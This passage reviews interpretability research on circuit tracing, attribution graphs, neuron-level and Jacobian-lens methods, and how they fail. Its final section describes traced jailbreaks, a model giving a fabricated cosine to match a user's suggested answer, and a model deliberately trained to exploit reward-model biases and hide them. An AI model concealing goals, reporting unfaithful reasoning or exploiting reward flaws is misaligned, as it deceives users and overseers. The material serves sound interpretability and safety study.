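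One layer after a change, its effects in the local replacement model and in the original model had a cosine similarity of 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The squared error was about 0.4 of the size of the effect, as expected for two effects of equal size at that angle, since $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Because the match gets worse over later layers, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

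### Concept swaps that failed

Swapping Texas for California worked well in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that was one prompt with hand-made groups. Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of similar swaps on Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a revised version of the 2025 paper on probe prompting. To test the labelled groups their program makes, they suppressed the groups for one entity, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model's continuation contained the start of the new answer.

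They used four kinds of question, each with an intermediate step, such as the state between a city and its capital. By default, they replaced the feature groups for the input, the intermediate step and the answer together, setting the new features to 20 times their normal activation. They then tried every combination of the three and searched for a better strength when a swap failed. The last column shows results for random sets of features with the same size and the same spread across layers. The failure counts are calculated from the published success rates.

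| Question | Swaps | Success at default settings | Success with best settings | Remaining failures | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | about 31% | 72.8% | 666 | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 6–7% | 77.8% | 20 | 0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | about 24% | 41.7% | 77 | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 3–4% | 18.9% | 73 | 1.1% |

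Even with the best settings, 836 of the 2,762 swaps (about 30%) failed. Choosing each swap's settings after seeing which ones work also makes the success rates higher than they would have been if the settings had been predicted in advance. But the random features had a similar advantage, with three attempts per swap and the same search over strengths, and they almost never worked, so the labels do contain information about what the features do.

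The criterion for success was also lenient. One swap between paintings counted as a success even though the probability of "Claude" (for Claude Monet) peaked at about 6% and "Georges" remained more likely.

The most relevant swaps for testing an intermediate step are those that changed only that step. At the default strength, changing only the state gave the right capital in 24.1% of cases, and changing only the book gave the right author in 63.3%. The rates were 9.1% for companies and 1.1% for painters. Changing the answer's features as well usually raises the success rate, but those features may promote the new answer directly, whether or not the model normally uses the intermediate step.

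Birardi and Paulo sorted the failures into five types. Three of them often reflect a badly chosen intervention more than a wrong label:

- **Overshoot.** The push was too strong. One swap to Oklahoma began with a fragment of computer code, but a strength of 5 gave the right answer. In one set of 42 such failures, the lower strength rescued 37.
- **Interference between groups.** The swap worked only when the researchers left the input's features alone. Amplifying features for "Finn" and "uckleberry" together, for example, did not produce Mark Twain.
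- **Noise from many features.** Changing many features at once drowned out the target. A swap from Indiana to Arkansas gave a meaningless token at strength 20 and "Little Rock" at 5.

In the fourth type, the advantage of the right answer disappeared at lower strengths, so no tested strength worked. The fifth type is the most worrying because the label was plausible but wrong or too broad. When the researchers replaced Windows with Oculus, the model produced "Rift", the product's name, instead of "Palmer", the founder's first name. The features in the "company" group apparently represented the product. Features labelled "Kansas" led the model to name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. A graph with these labels would look sensible, and adjusting the strength doesn't correct the labels.

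Some failures aren't evidence against the labels, though. Gemma-2-2B gives some state capitals a low probability even without an intervention, and those states were hard to use as swap targets. The graphs also hold attention fixed while the swaps let it change, which may explain some of the failures.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds a learned mechanism in one must be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that many interpretability methods make this mistake. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for chance, so some appeared to respond.

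The paper cites similar results for several methods. Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in untrained language models. Circuit searches find circuits, often many incompatible ones, in random toy networks. Causal abstraction looks for parts of a network that behave like the steps of a proposed algorithm. It can also succeed on random networks if the matching between steps and parts is flexible enough.

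Méloux and colleagues also tested probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. This is probably because words such as "terrible" already reveal the sentiment, and some of that information remains in the activations of a random network. The probes' success therefore doesn't show that the trained model computed the sentiment, even though the information they found is real.

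Comparing a trained model with random networks can also support a claim. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places worked fairly well on the initial vectors of a small Pythia model and slightly worse after those vectors had passed through random layers. The probes did significantly better on the trained model's final layers than on those of the random versions, so some of their accuracy there came from training.

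The deeper problem, according to the paper, is that the evidence often fits several explanations equally well. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out. More formally, let $q$ be a question about the model, such as what it would output after a certain intervention. The average error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(q(\text{model}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

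where $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation and $D$ measures how far it is from the true one. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error.

The paper gives a small example. A model copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The output always equals $X$. A circuit with only A reproduces this perfectly, as does one with only B, so the usual test of faithfulness can't choose between them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But forcing each component to 1 while $X$ is 0 separates the candidates:

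| | Output on ordinary inputs | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | $X$ | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | $X$ | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | $X$ | 1 | 1 |

The Dallas prompt has the same structure, since the shortcut and the route through Texas both lead to "Austin". Swapping in California helped because the two routes then gave different answers. But in a large network, backup routes may operate only on some prompts, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the routes.

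Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions it is meant to answer and which alternatives they considered, and report how much error remains. They should also report how much the result varies with the data and settings. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. Finally, they should run the same method on $B$ randomised networks and calculate

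$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, $p$ is $1/21$, or just under 0.05. Some versions of this test need only one extra run of the model per random copy, so saving compute is a weak reason to skip it. But the paper calls correcting for such artefacts a "low bar". An explanation can do better than chance and still be wrong, like the "Kansas" label. The paper's random-network results also come from methods other than transcoder attribution graphs, so they are a reason to test those graphs in the same way but don't prove that the graphs fail.

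### Known faults of input attribution

Researchers used random networks to test input attribution well before they used them to test sparse autoencoders. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, still looked plausible after the network's weights were randomized. Such a map can follow the outlines of an object without depending on what the network learned. Later work showed that small changes to an input could alter an attribution almost arbitrarily without changing the prediction.

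Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these problems to choices that users rarely see. One is the baseline, the reference input with which a method compares the real one. In many methods, the token scores must add up to the difference in output between the two:

$$\sum_i \text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

If the baseline for the Dallas prompt contains "Oakland", the score of "Austin" should fall a lot and "Dallas" should get most of the credit. If it contains "Houston", the correct answer is still Austin, so there may be almost no difference to divide up and "Dallas" may score close to zero. Both results can be correct, because the first explains why the model chose Austin over Sacramento and the second measures how much the answer depends on the city being Dallas rather than another Texan city. A heat map shown without its baseline is therefore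 easy to misread.

Gradient saturation is a problem for methods that measure the gradient only at the actual input. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the gradient is zero, so input-times-gradient attributes nothing to $x$, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient from 0 to 2, which is 0.5, and multiplies it by the distance of 2 to get the correct total of 1. Saturation also affects probabilities. When "Austin" has a probability of 98%, the gradient of that probability with respect to its own logit is only $0.98 \times 0.02$, or about 0.02, which is one reason to explain logits instead of probabilities.

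Perturbation methods have a different weakness, because removing or replacing words can create text unlike anything in the model's training data. If a prompt mentions "Dallas, Texas" and a method replaces "Texas" with "California", the model's response may reflect the strange combination rather than how much "Texas" normally matters. Using only replacements that are likely given the remaining words would avoid such combinations, but "Dallas" makes "Texas" so likely that the method would give "Texas" little credit even if the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree in general only when the parts of the input are independent, which words in a sentence almost never are.

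Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report these with the scores.

### Why some tests still separate good explanations from bad ones

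Some readable explanations are better supported than others. An intervention is strong evidence for an explanation when it produces a specific new answer that would be unlikely by chance. A random network might yield features with sensible labels, but it contains no information about state capitals, so replacing "Texas" with "California" would not make it answer "Sacramento". Stopping the old answer is much weaker evidence, since intervening on random sets of features can often do that too.

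Birardi and Paulo compared several explanations of the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B by using them to try to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to "Austin". The groups of features made by their program worked for 40 states, and a person's groups worked for 38. The 100 most influential features, without labels, worked for only six. When the researchers kept the person's features but shuffled the labels, none of the swaps worked, so the difference came from knowing what each group was supposed to do.

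Blind predictions make such tests harder to pass by luck or by changing the details to fit the results. Researchers fix the labels, the strength of the intervention and the expected answer before seeing the results. Ideally, they also include rival explanations that imply different answers. The Dallas study did part of this by fixing its groups in advance. Exact predictions can also expose errors that a vaguer test would miss, such as the altered sum that came out as 91 instead of 92.

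## Do the failures share a cause, and is it in the method or the model?

Three explanations could each account for many of the failures. The method may have held fixed or left out whatever decided the answer. The prompt may have been unlike the text from which the transcoder learned its features. Or the model's computation may be too large to describe briefly. The first two would be faults of the method, which better tools could correct, while the third would be a property of the model.

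The table lists some of the failures with the repairs that researchers have tried.

| Failure | What the method left out | Repair tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the model copies "Sally" | The cause of the attention pattern | Splitting attention scores into feature pairs | A short account that interventions supported |
| Why the model answers B | The cause of the attention pattern | Splitting attention scores into feature pairs | One more step explained, but error nodes hide the rest |
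| Why the model refuses the jumbled password request | Most of the activity on the jumbled words | Larger dictionaries | Less error in general, but unclear for this prompt |
| Why the model doesn't decline the Michael Jordan question | An inactive feature | Comparison with the Michael Batkin prompt | A partial account |
| Why GPT-2 small picks the wrong name | Heads outside the circuit | Adding 63 heads, each at one position | Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% |
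| Whether written reasoning reflects the computation | Most output tokens | Graphs for selected tokens | Verdicts matched human labels in 69–78% of cases, but named no steps |
| No general "say 'during'" feature | Nothing, but many narrow features share the job | A larger dictionary | The features became narrower |
| "Kansas" features lead to Hutchinson | Nothing, but the label is wrong | Changing the intervention's strength | The label is still wrong |

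### Omitted causes

Almost any failed explanation leaves out the cause of the behavior, so attributing the failure to an omission explains little unless someone can name the missing quantity, add it back and get an explanation. This worked for the Aunt Sally prompt and, to a large extent, for the wrong names in GPT-2 small. It worked less well for the multiple-choice question, where the repair to attention led back to a step that error nodes hid.

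Most of these omissions come from the design of attribution graphs. An attribution graph splits the score of one output token into a sum of contributions, which works only if attention is frozen and error nodes account for what the other contributions miss. Inactive features add nothing to the sum, so the graph leaves them out. Undoing any of these choices means losing something else, as when Kamath and colleagues gave up the transcoder to explain attention.

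The activity that a dictionary fails to reproduce can matter a lot, even if the reconstruction looks close. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. The estimate is rough and concerns older autoencoders, but it suggests that error nodes can hide important parts of a computation.

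Some failures don't fit this explanation. The "Kansas" features were in the graph, but the labelling program described them wrongly. Before any attribution, Tan and colleagues excluded most of the wrong answers they had collected, often because no single token would have corrected the answer. This could be called an omission of other output tokens, but if a model lacks the skill for a task, there may be no correct computation to compare with the faulty one.

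### Unfamiliar prompts

The jumbled password request and rare names are the best evidence for this explanation, but most of the other failures involve ordinary text, such as a sentence about an aunt or a question about the Second World War. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of gap in circuits made of attention heads, which don't depend on a learned dictionary. Long prompts aren't necessarily unfamiliar to a dictionary, since Llama Scope's autoencoders worked nearly as well on long texts.

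A direct test would be to trace the password request in both normal and jumbled spelling. If the model refused both and error nodes dominated only the jumbled version, the spelling would be the likely cause.

### Computations too large to summarise

Size is the hardest cause to test, because someone who has not found a short account can't tell whether one exists. A successful repair is more informative. The repaired accounts of Aunt Sally and the yellow banana have only a few steps, so size did not cause those failures.

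It could still be the obstacle for graphs with hundreds of important nodes, or for mistakes that depend on many small influences. This is hard to judge. For the wrong names in GPT-2 small, for example, most of the recovered mistakes passed through the S-inhibition heads, even though the 63 added heads look like a large computation.

Omission therefore covers the most failures, and several of them are clearly faults of the method. The rest could be due to either the method or the model. Studying the same model and prompt with a different method is one way to test this. If that method explains the answer, the model's computation was not too complicated to explain.

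### The return to neurons

Researchers built circuit tracing on learned features because they believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts. If most neurons don't, error nodes and split features are avoidable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for this mixing. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence.

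The essay's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. The audits counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. About 90% of the poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. For comparison, it cites a 2023 OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

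Better tools and newer models may explain much of the increase, but the percentage also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls such growth recursive generalization and treats the neuron as having one job with offshoots. A stricter reader might count two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations.

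In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more exact measurements for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what drove each neuron and what later used its output. Most neurons had either a single kind of use or one that mattered far more than the others.

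They then used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron and tested how well the descriptions predicted its activity. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because few random passages will resemble the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. These are good results for individual neurons, but explaining an answer also requires describing the way many neurons work together.

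### What a neuron adds

Neurons can look confusing if one studies only the texts that activate them. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$m = \sum_n a_n w_n,$$

where the activation $a_n$ changes from token to token but the vector $w_n$ is always the same. A neuron may therefore respond to unrelated texts and still add the same concept each time.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that raises the score of "John" on two prompts, one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have little in common, but the neuron's contribution makes sense in both. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not include the name.

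The study, published in November 2026 as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. This figure concerns what neurons add rather than what activates them, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons respond to only one subject or directly confirm Goodfire's 90%.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable, though an explanation of how the model recalls it may be long.

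Neurons also have some practical use without further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Clean neurons can still be numerous

Switching to neurons removes error nodes and avoids feature splitting by a dictionary, but it doesn't make the computation small. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

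Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Qwen3 family, the number rose from 31,000 to 187,000.

These neurons have to support all of the model's predictions on ordinary text, but a single answer may depend on far fewer. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for their test of subject-verb agreement. Even so, a model with readable neurons could easily produce an answer that has no short explanation.

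Neuron graphs can also leave out the cause of an attention pattern. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models probably pack many concepts into the residual stream, where space is limited, but not into their neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Attention heads read the residual stream, so if this argument is right, researchers may still need learned features to explain attention even if every neuron is clean.

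### The choice of text

How interpretable a neuron looks can also depend on the text used to test it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to both Goodfire publications. It argues that interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly, so explaining familiar text is a weak test. It suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps you predict the model's behavior more than reading the prompt does.

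The post asks for tests on several kinds of text:

- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process
- random words and phrases
- tokens and sequences known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other text that developers emphasise in training
- malicious prompts and attempts to get around safeguards

The jumbled password request combines features of two of these kinds of text, and circuit tracing did badly on it. So a method could do well on an average sample of text and still fail on the prompts an investigator most wants to understand. Goodfire's main figures don't give separate results for these kinds of text.

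The study by inneratom-ai offers some indirect evidence for the objection. Neurons inside experts seem unusually selective, but they receive only the tokens that the router sends to their expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The study does not yet include this check for the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

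The vector a neuron adds doesn't change with the prompt, which partly answers the objection. If researchers have understood that vector correctly, their description of it should apply to strange text too. But strange text may activate an unusual combination of neurons, and later layers may use the result differently. Researchers would need to run tests on such text to find out how much this matters.

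### The Jacobian lens

A different approach is to read out the concepts present at each layer without tracing the connections between them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one token affects the final layer at that token and all later ones. They average the result over many tokens and 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

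$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into a score for every token, the same way the model converts the output of its last layer. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general tendency from its effects on one prompt. In an invented example, a direction raises the score of "spider" by 4 on one prompt and by 2 on another. It raises the score of "8" by 3 on the first prompt and lowers it by 3 on the second. The averages are 3 for "spider" and 0 for "8", so the lens associates the direction with spiders.

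For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the activations and left the rest unchanged. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", for example, would then have 1 and 5. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. By the standard used for attribution graphs, this is a usable explanation.

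### How researchers scored the lens

To compare the J-lens with older lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The sets covered multi-step facts, prompts in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, passages that suggest an unnamed concept, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. They counted a concept as found if it appeared among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. A lens that found 40 of 50 concepts in its top ten tokens, for instance, would have a pass@10 score of 0.8. They then combined the scores for different values of $k$ into one number.

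The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion directly to earlier layers, was modest on multi-step facts and on passages that suggest a concept. On multi-step facts, removing the directions the J-lens found changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those the older lenses found.

In a separate test on 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the corresponding new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer itself, which suggests that they changed an intermediate step rather than inserting the new answer directly.

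These scores are encouraging, but the researchers knew which word to look for. They also chose intermediate concepts that are single tokens, as the basic J-lens requires. Someone investigating an unexpected answer would have to pick the relevant words from long lists at many layers and positions.

### Refinements and limits

Gurnee and colleagues extended the lens to longer words. For each of about 12,700 words, they collected passages written so that the word would come next. They used the average activation just before the word, after some adjustments, as the word's direction. With this "template lens", replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The original lens could register only the first fragment of each name. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps before it.

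Another refinement, the J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*), deals with noisy measurements. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a separate average for each one. It then combines the averages using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. Like the R-lens, an earlier refinement, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation. It also filters out irrelevant tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but their short announcement gives no scores.

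None of these lenses shows how the concepts are connected. If a reading contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the connection may be obvious, but on a less familiar prompt it may not be. A concept can also appear without affecting the answer. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed which language the model named, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

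The lens can miss information that the model does use. When the model continued a passage whose lines had a certain width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but character counts appeared in the readings only when the researchers asked for them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the lens mainly captures information the model can report or use flexibly, while more automatic processing happens elsewhere. They can't yet predict which tasks rely on which kind of processing.

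### Tests on the prompts that failed

These neuron and lens results don't settle whether circuit tracing's failures lie in the method or the model, because none of them comes from the prompts where it failed. The closest comparison is between two prompts about opposites. The original graph for the French word "petit" didn't show what reversed the meaning. On a similar Chinese prompt in a different model, the J-lens showed "opposite" and then "big" before the model answered. The concept "opposite" would help explain the reversal, but the J-lens didn't show how attention used it, as Kamath and colleagues' repair of the graph did.

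The lens might be more useful for the unexplained mathematics mistake, in which a small Qwen3 model ranked 0 above 1 as the next digit of its approximation. On the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49. Applying it to the Qwen3 mistake could show whether the correct digit ever appeared in the middle layers. If it did, the search for the cause could focus on the later layers, where the model lost it.

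## Which safety-relevant behaviours have been traced, and under what conditions?

Most of the prompts discussed so far are about capitals, names and sums. Safety researchers are more interested in why a model refuses a dangerous request, misreports its own reasoning or pursues a goal its users don't know about. Lindsey and colleagues traced examples of all three, and other researchers have since traced several more.

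### Refusing a harmful request

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise them together. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers could trace the decision from that token.

In the graph, features for the two chemicals activated features for the danger of mixing them, which the prompt doesn't mention. The danger features activated features for harmful requests, which led to features for refusing and then to the output "I". The interventions fitted this account well. When the researchers suppressed the danger features, the model wrote the advertisement, although it eventually added a warning. When they suppressed only the harmful-request features, it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement,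 presumably because the danger features were still active.

Because one prompt can't show how refusal works in general, the researchers made graphs for 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. These features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, so refusal is probably more complicated than a single yes-or-no test. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data (general text, without the assistant's conversations) contained very few refusal features.

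Refusal also looks fairly compact with a different method. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) computed a "refusal direction" in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by subtracting its average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They then removed this direction from the model and searched for the connections between components that could restore it. Just 699 of 260,956 connections restored 98.8% of the signal.

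A similar search for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, needed 16,451 connections to pass the researchers' threshold of 85%, though 3,403 connections reached 82%. The two searches disturbed the model in different ways, so their counts are only roughly comparable. In a second test, resetting the model's whole state at one layer to its value under a non-sycophantic instruction removed 81% of the instruction's effect. Resetting only one sycophancy direction at that layer removed 30%, so a direction can be good for steering a behaviour but explain less than a third of it.

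### Two jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Lindsey and colleagues traced one that disguised the subject of a request for dangerous instructions. The model named the subject, wrote a sentence of partial instructions and then refused to continue.

The model apparently named the subject before it understood the request. According to the graph, it assembled the word from separate pieces without representing the subject as a whole, so nothing activated the features for harmful requests. The model's own first sentence later activated them, and it refused.

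The graphs were less helpful in explaining why the model didn't refuse as soon as it had written the word. They showed mostly copying and grammar, and the refusal features that might have mattered were inactive or weak. The researchers compared these graphs with one for the undisguised request and hypothesised that attention had failed to connect the subject with the request for instructions. When they activated a feature for that combination at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply, the model could refuse immediately. This worked only if they let the attention patterns change, so part of the mechanism lies outside the standard graph.

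Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak*, examined a request disguised in a different way, which the same model refused. They had planned to use it as a baseline and expected it to work like an ordinary refusal. But the graph contained no features specific to making a weapon, and the verb in the request had very little influence. This suggested that the model would still refuse if the verb were replaced with a harmless one, and it did, in almost the same words.

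This is some of the best evidence for circuit tracing on a safety question, because the graph led to a prediction that the researchers hadn't expected and could check without looking inside the model. The graph still didn't explain the refusal, because the harmful-request features got much of their input from error nodes.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps may not be the ones they used. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't compute that cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the final answer 4.

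The graph traced the 0.8 back to the user's suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, which means the model had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently ended at the new one. In a control problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root correctly whatever the user suggested.

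The account doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention. The researchers also started with a clear guess about the mechanism, and they describe the example as somewhat artificial.

Across many more examples of written reasoning, the detector by Shen and colleagues was right in 69–78% of cases, against 53–74% for a language model that judged the text alone. The circuits therefore seem to add useful information, but it is harder to say how much, because the human labels rest on observable signs of unfaithfulness rather than a verified account of what the model computed. In most cases, detectors also transferred poorly between mathematics and other subjects.

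### A hidden goal that was active in every dialogue

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a separate model that scores answers according to what people prefer. The language model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to do this. Those researchers trained it on fictional documents about the biases of reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of them. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not disclose what it was doing when asked.

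One transcoder feature represented these biases. In ordinary text, it was active almost only in passages about the fictional research, but it was also active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried, whatever the subject. When they presented the same sentences without the dialogue format, it was active in one of the 100. The transcoder was trained without any dialogues, but in this case it still detected the feature in them.

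The researchers traced three examples of the resulting behaviour:

- **Poems.** The model tended to add an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.
- **Law schools.** After listing law schools, the model urged the user to call the emergency services in 42% of replies and to vote in 56%. With the bias features suppressed, the rates were 6% and 0%.
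- **Soup.** The model named chocolate as the best ingredient. The bias features contributed only weakly, and most of the support came from ordinary cooking features.

In the last example, training had apparently built a direct habit alongside the general goal. Pushing the bias features below zero still changed the answer to "vegetables", but an explanation based on the goal alone would leave out most of the cause.

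The hidden goal was easy to trace partly because it was always active. The documents also described the biases explicitly, which made the transcoder more likely to learn a feature for them. And Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for, unlike the teams that audited the same model blind.

### Wrong answers under harmful framing

Another case depended on Kamath and colleagues' method for explaining attention. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129). This is about chance, so the model wasn't choosing the wrong option every time.

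The researchers tested three explanations in turn. If the harmful statement had changed which answer the model took to be true, the model's "correct answer" features should have moved to the wrong option, but they stayed stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases. If a late step had reversed the choice, the attention heads that normally select the answer should still have attended to the right option, but they no longer did so reliably.

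That left interference with attention itself as the explanation. A feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" is usually active when the model declines a request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, it combined with features for harmful content to lower the attention score. The effect of this pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, as did suppressing it only where it influenced what some middle-layer heads attended to.

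Other tests gave weaker support. Strengthening a harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing one on the right option did not consistently restore the correct answer. The features also don't capture some of the activity involved in the interaction. Goel and colleagues present all of these findings as preliminary.

A standard attribution graph would have missed the main step because it holds attention fixed. The format also made the behaviour easier to trace, because every answer was a single letter, the two options were at known positions, and each question had a matching version without the harmful statement. Earlier work had already identified the attention heads that select answers. Researchers would have none of these advantages if a model withheld information in an essay by being vague.

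### Harmful advice and misaligned answers across many prompts

Explanations that hold for many prompts are more useful for safety than explanations of one. In their paper on *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues studied a jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice. They traced 150 variants of the prompt, whose success rates varied widely, and used a program to sort the neurons involved into 20 groups and label them. They then silenced each group or doubled its activations on the basic prompt, generated 50 replies each time, and had another language model judge whether the advice was harmful.

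| Group of neurons | Harmful replies when silenced | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| No change to any group | 28% | 28% |
| Redirects questions about pills towards safety | 88% | 20% |
| Responds to one word in the user's complaint | 12% | 90% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "Urgent medication reminders" | 0% | 52% |
| "Unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |

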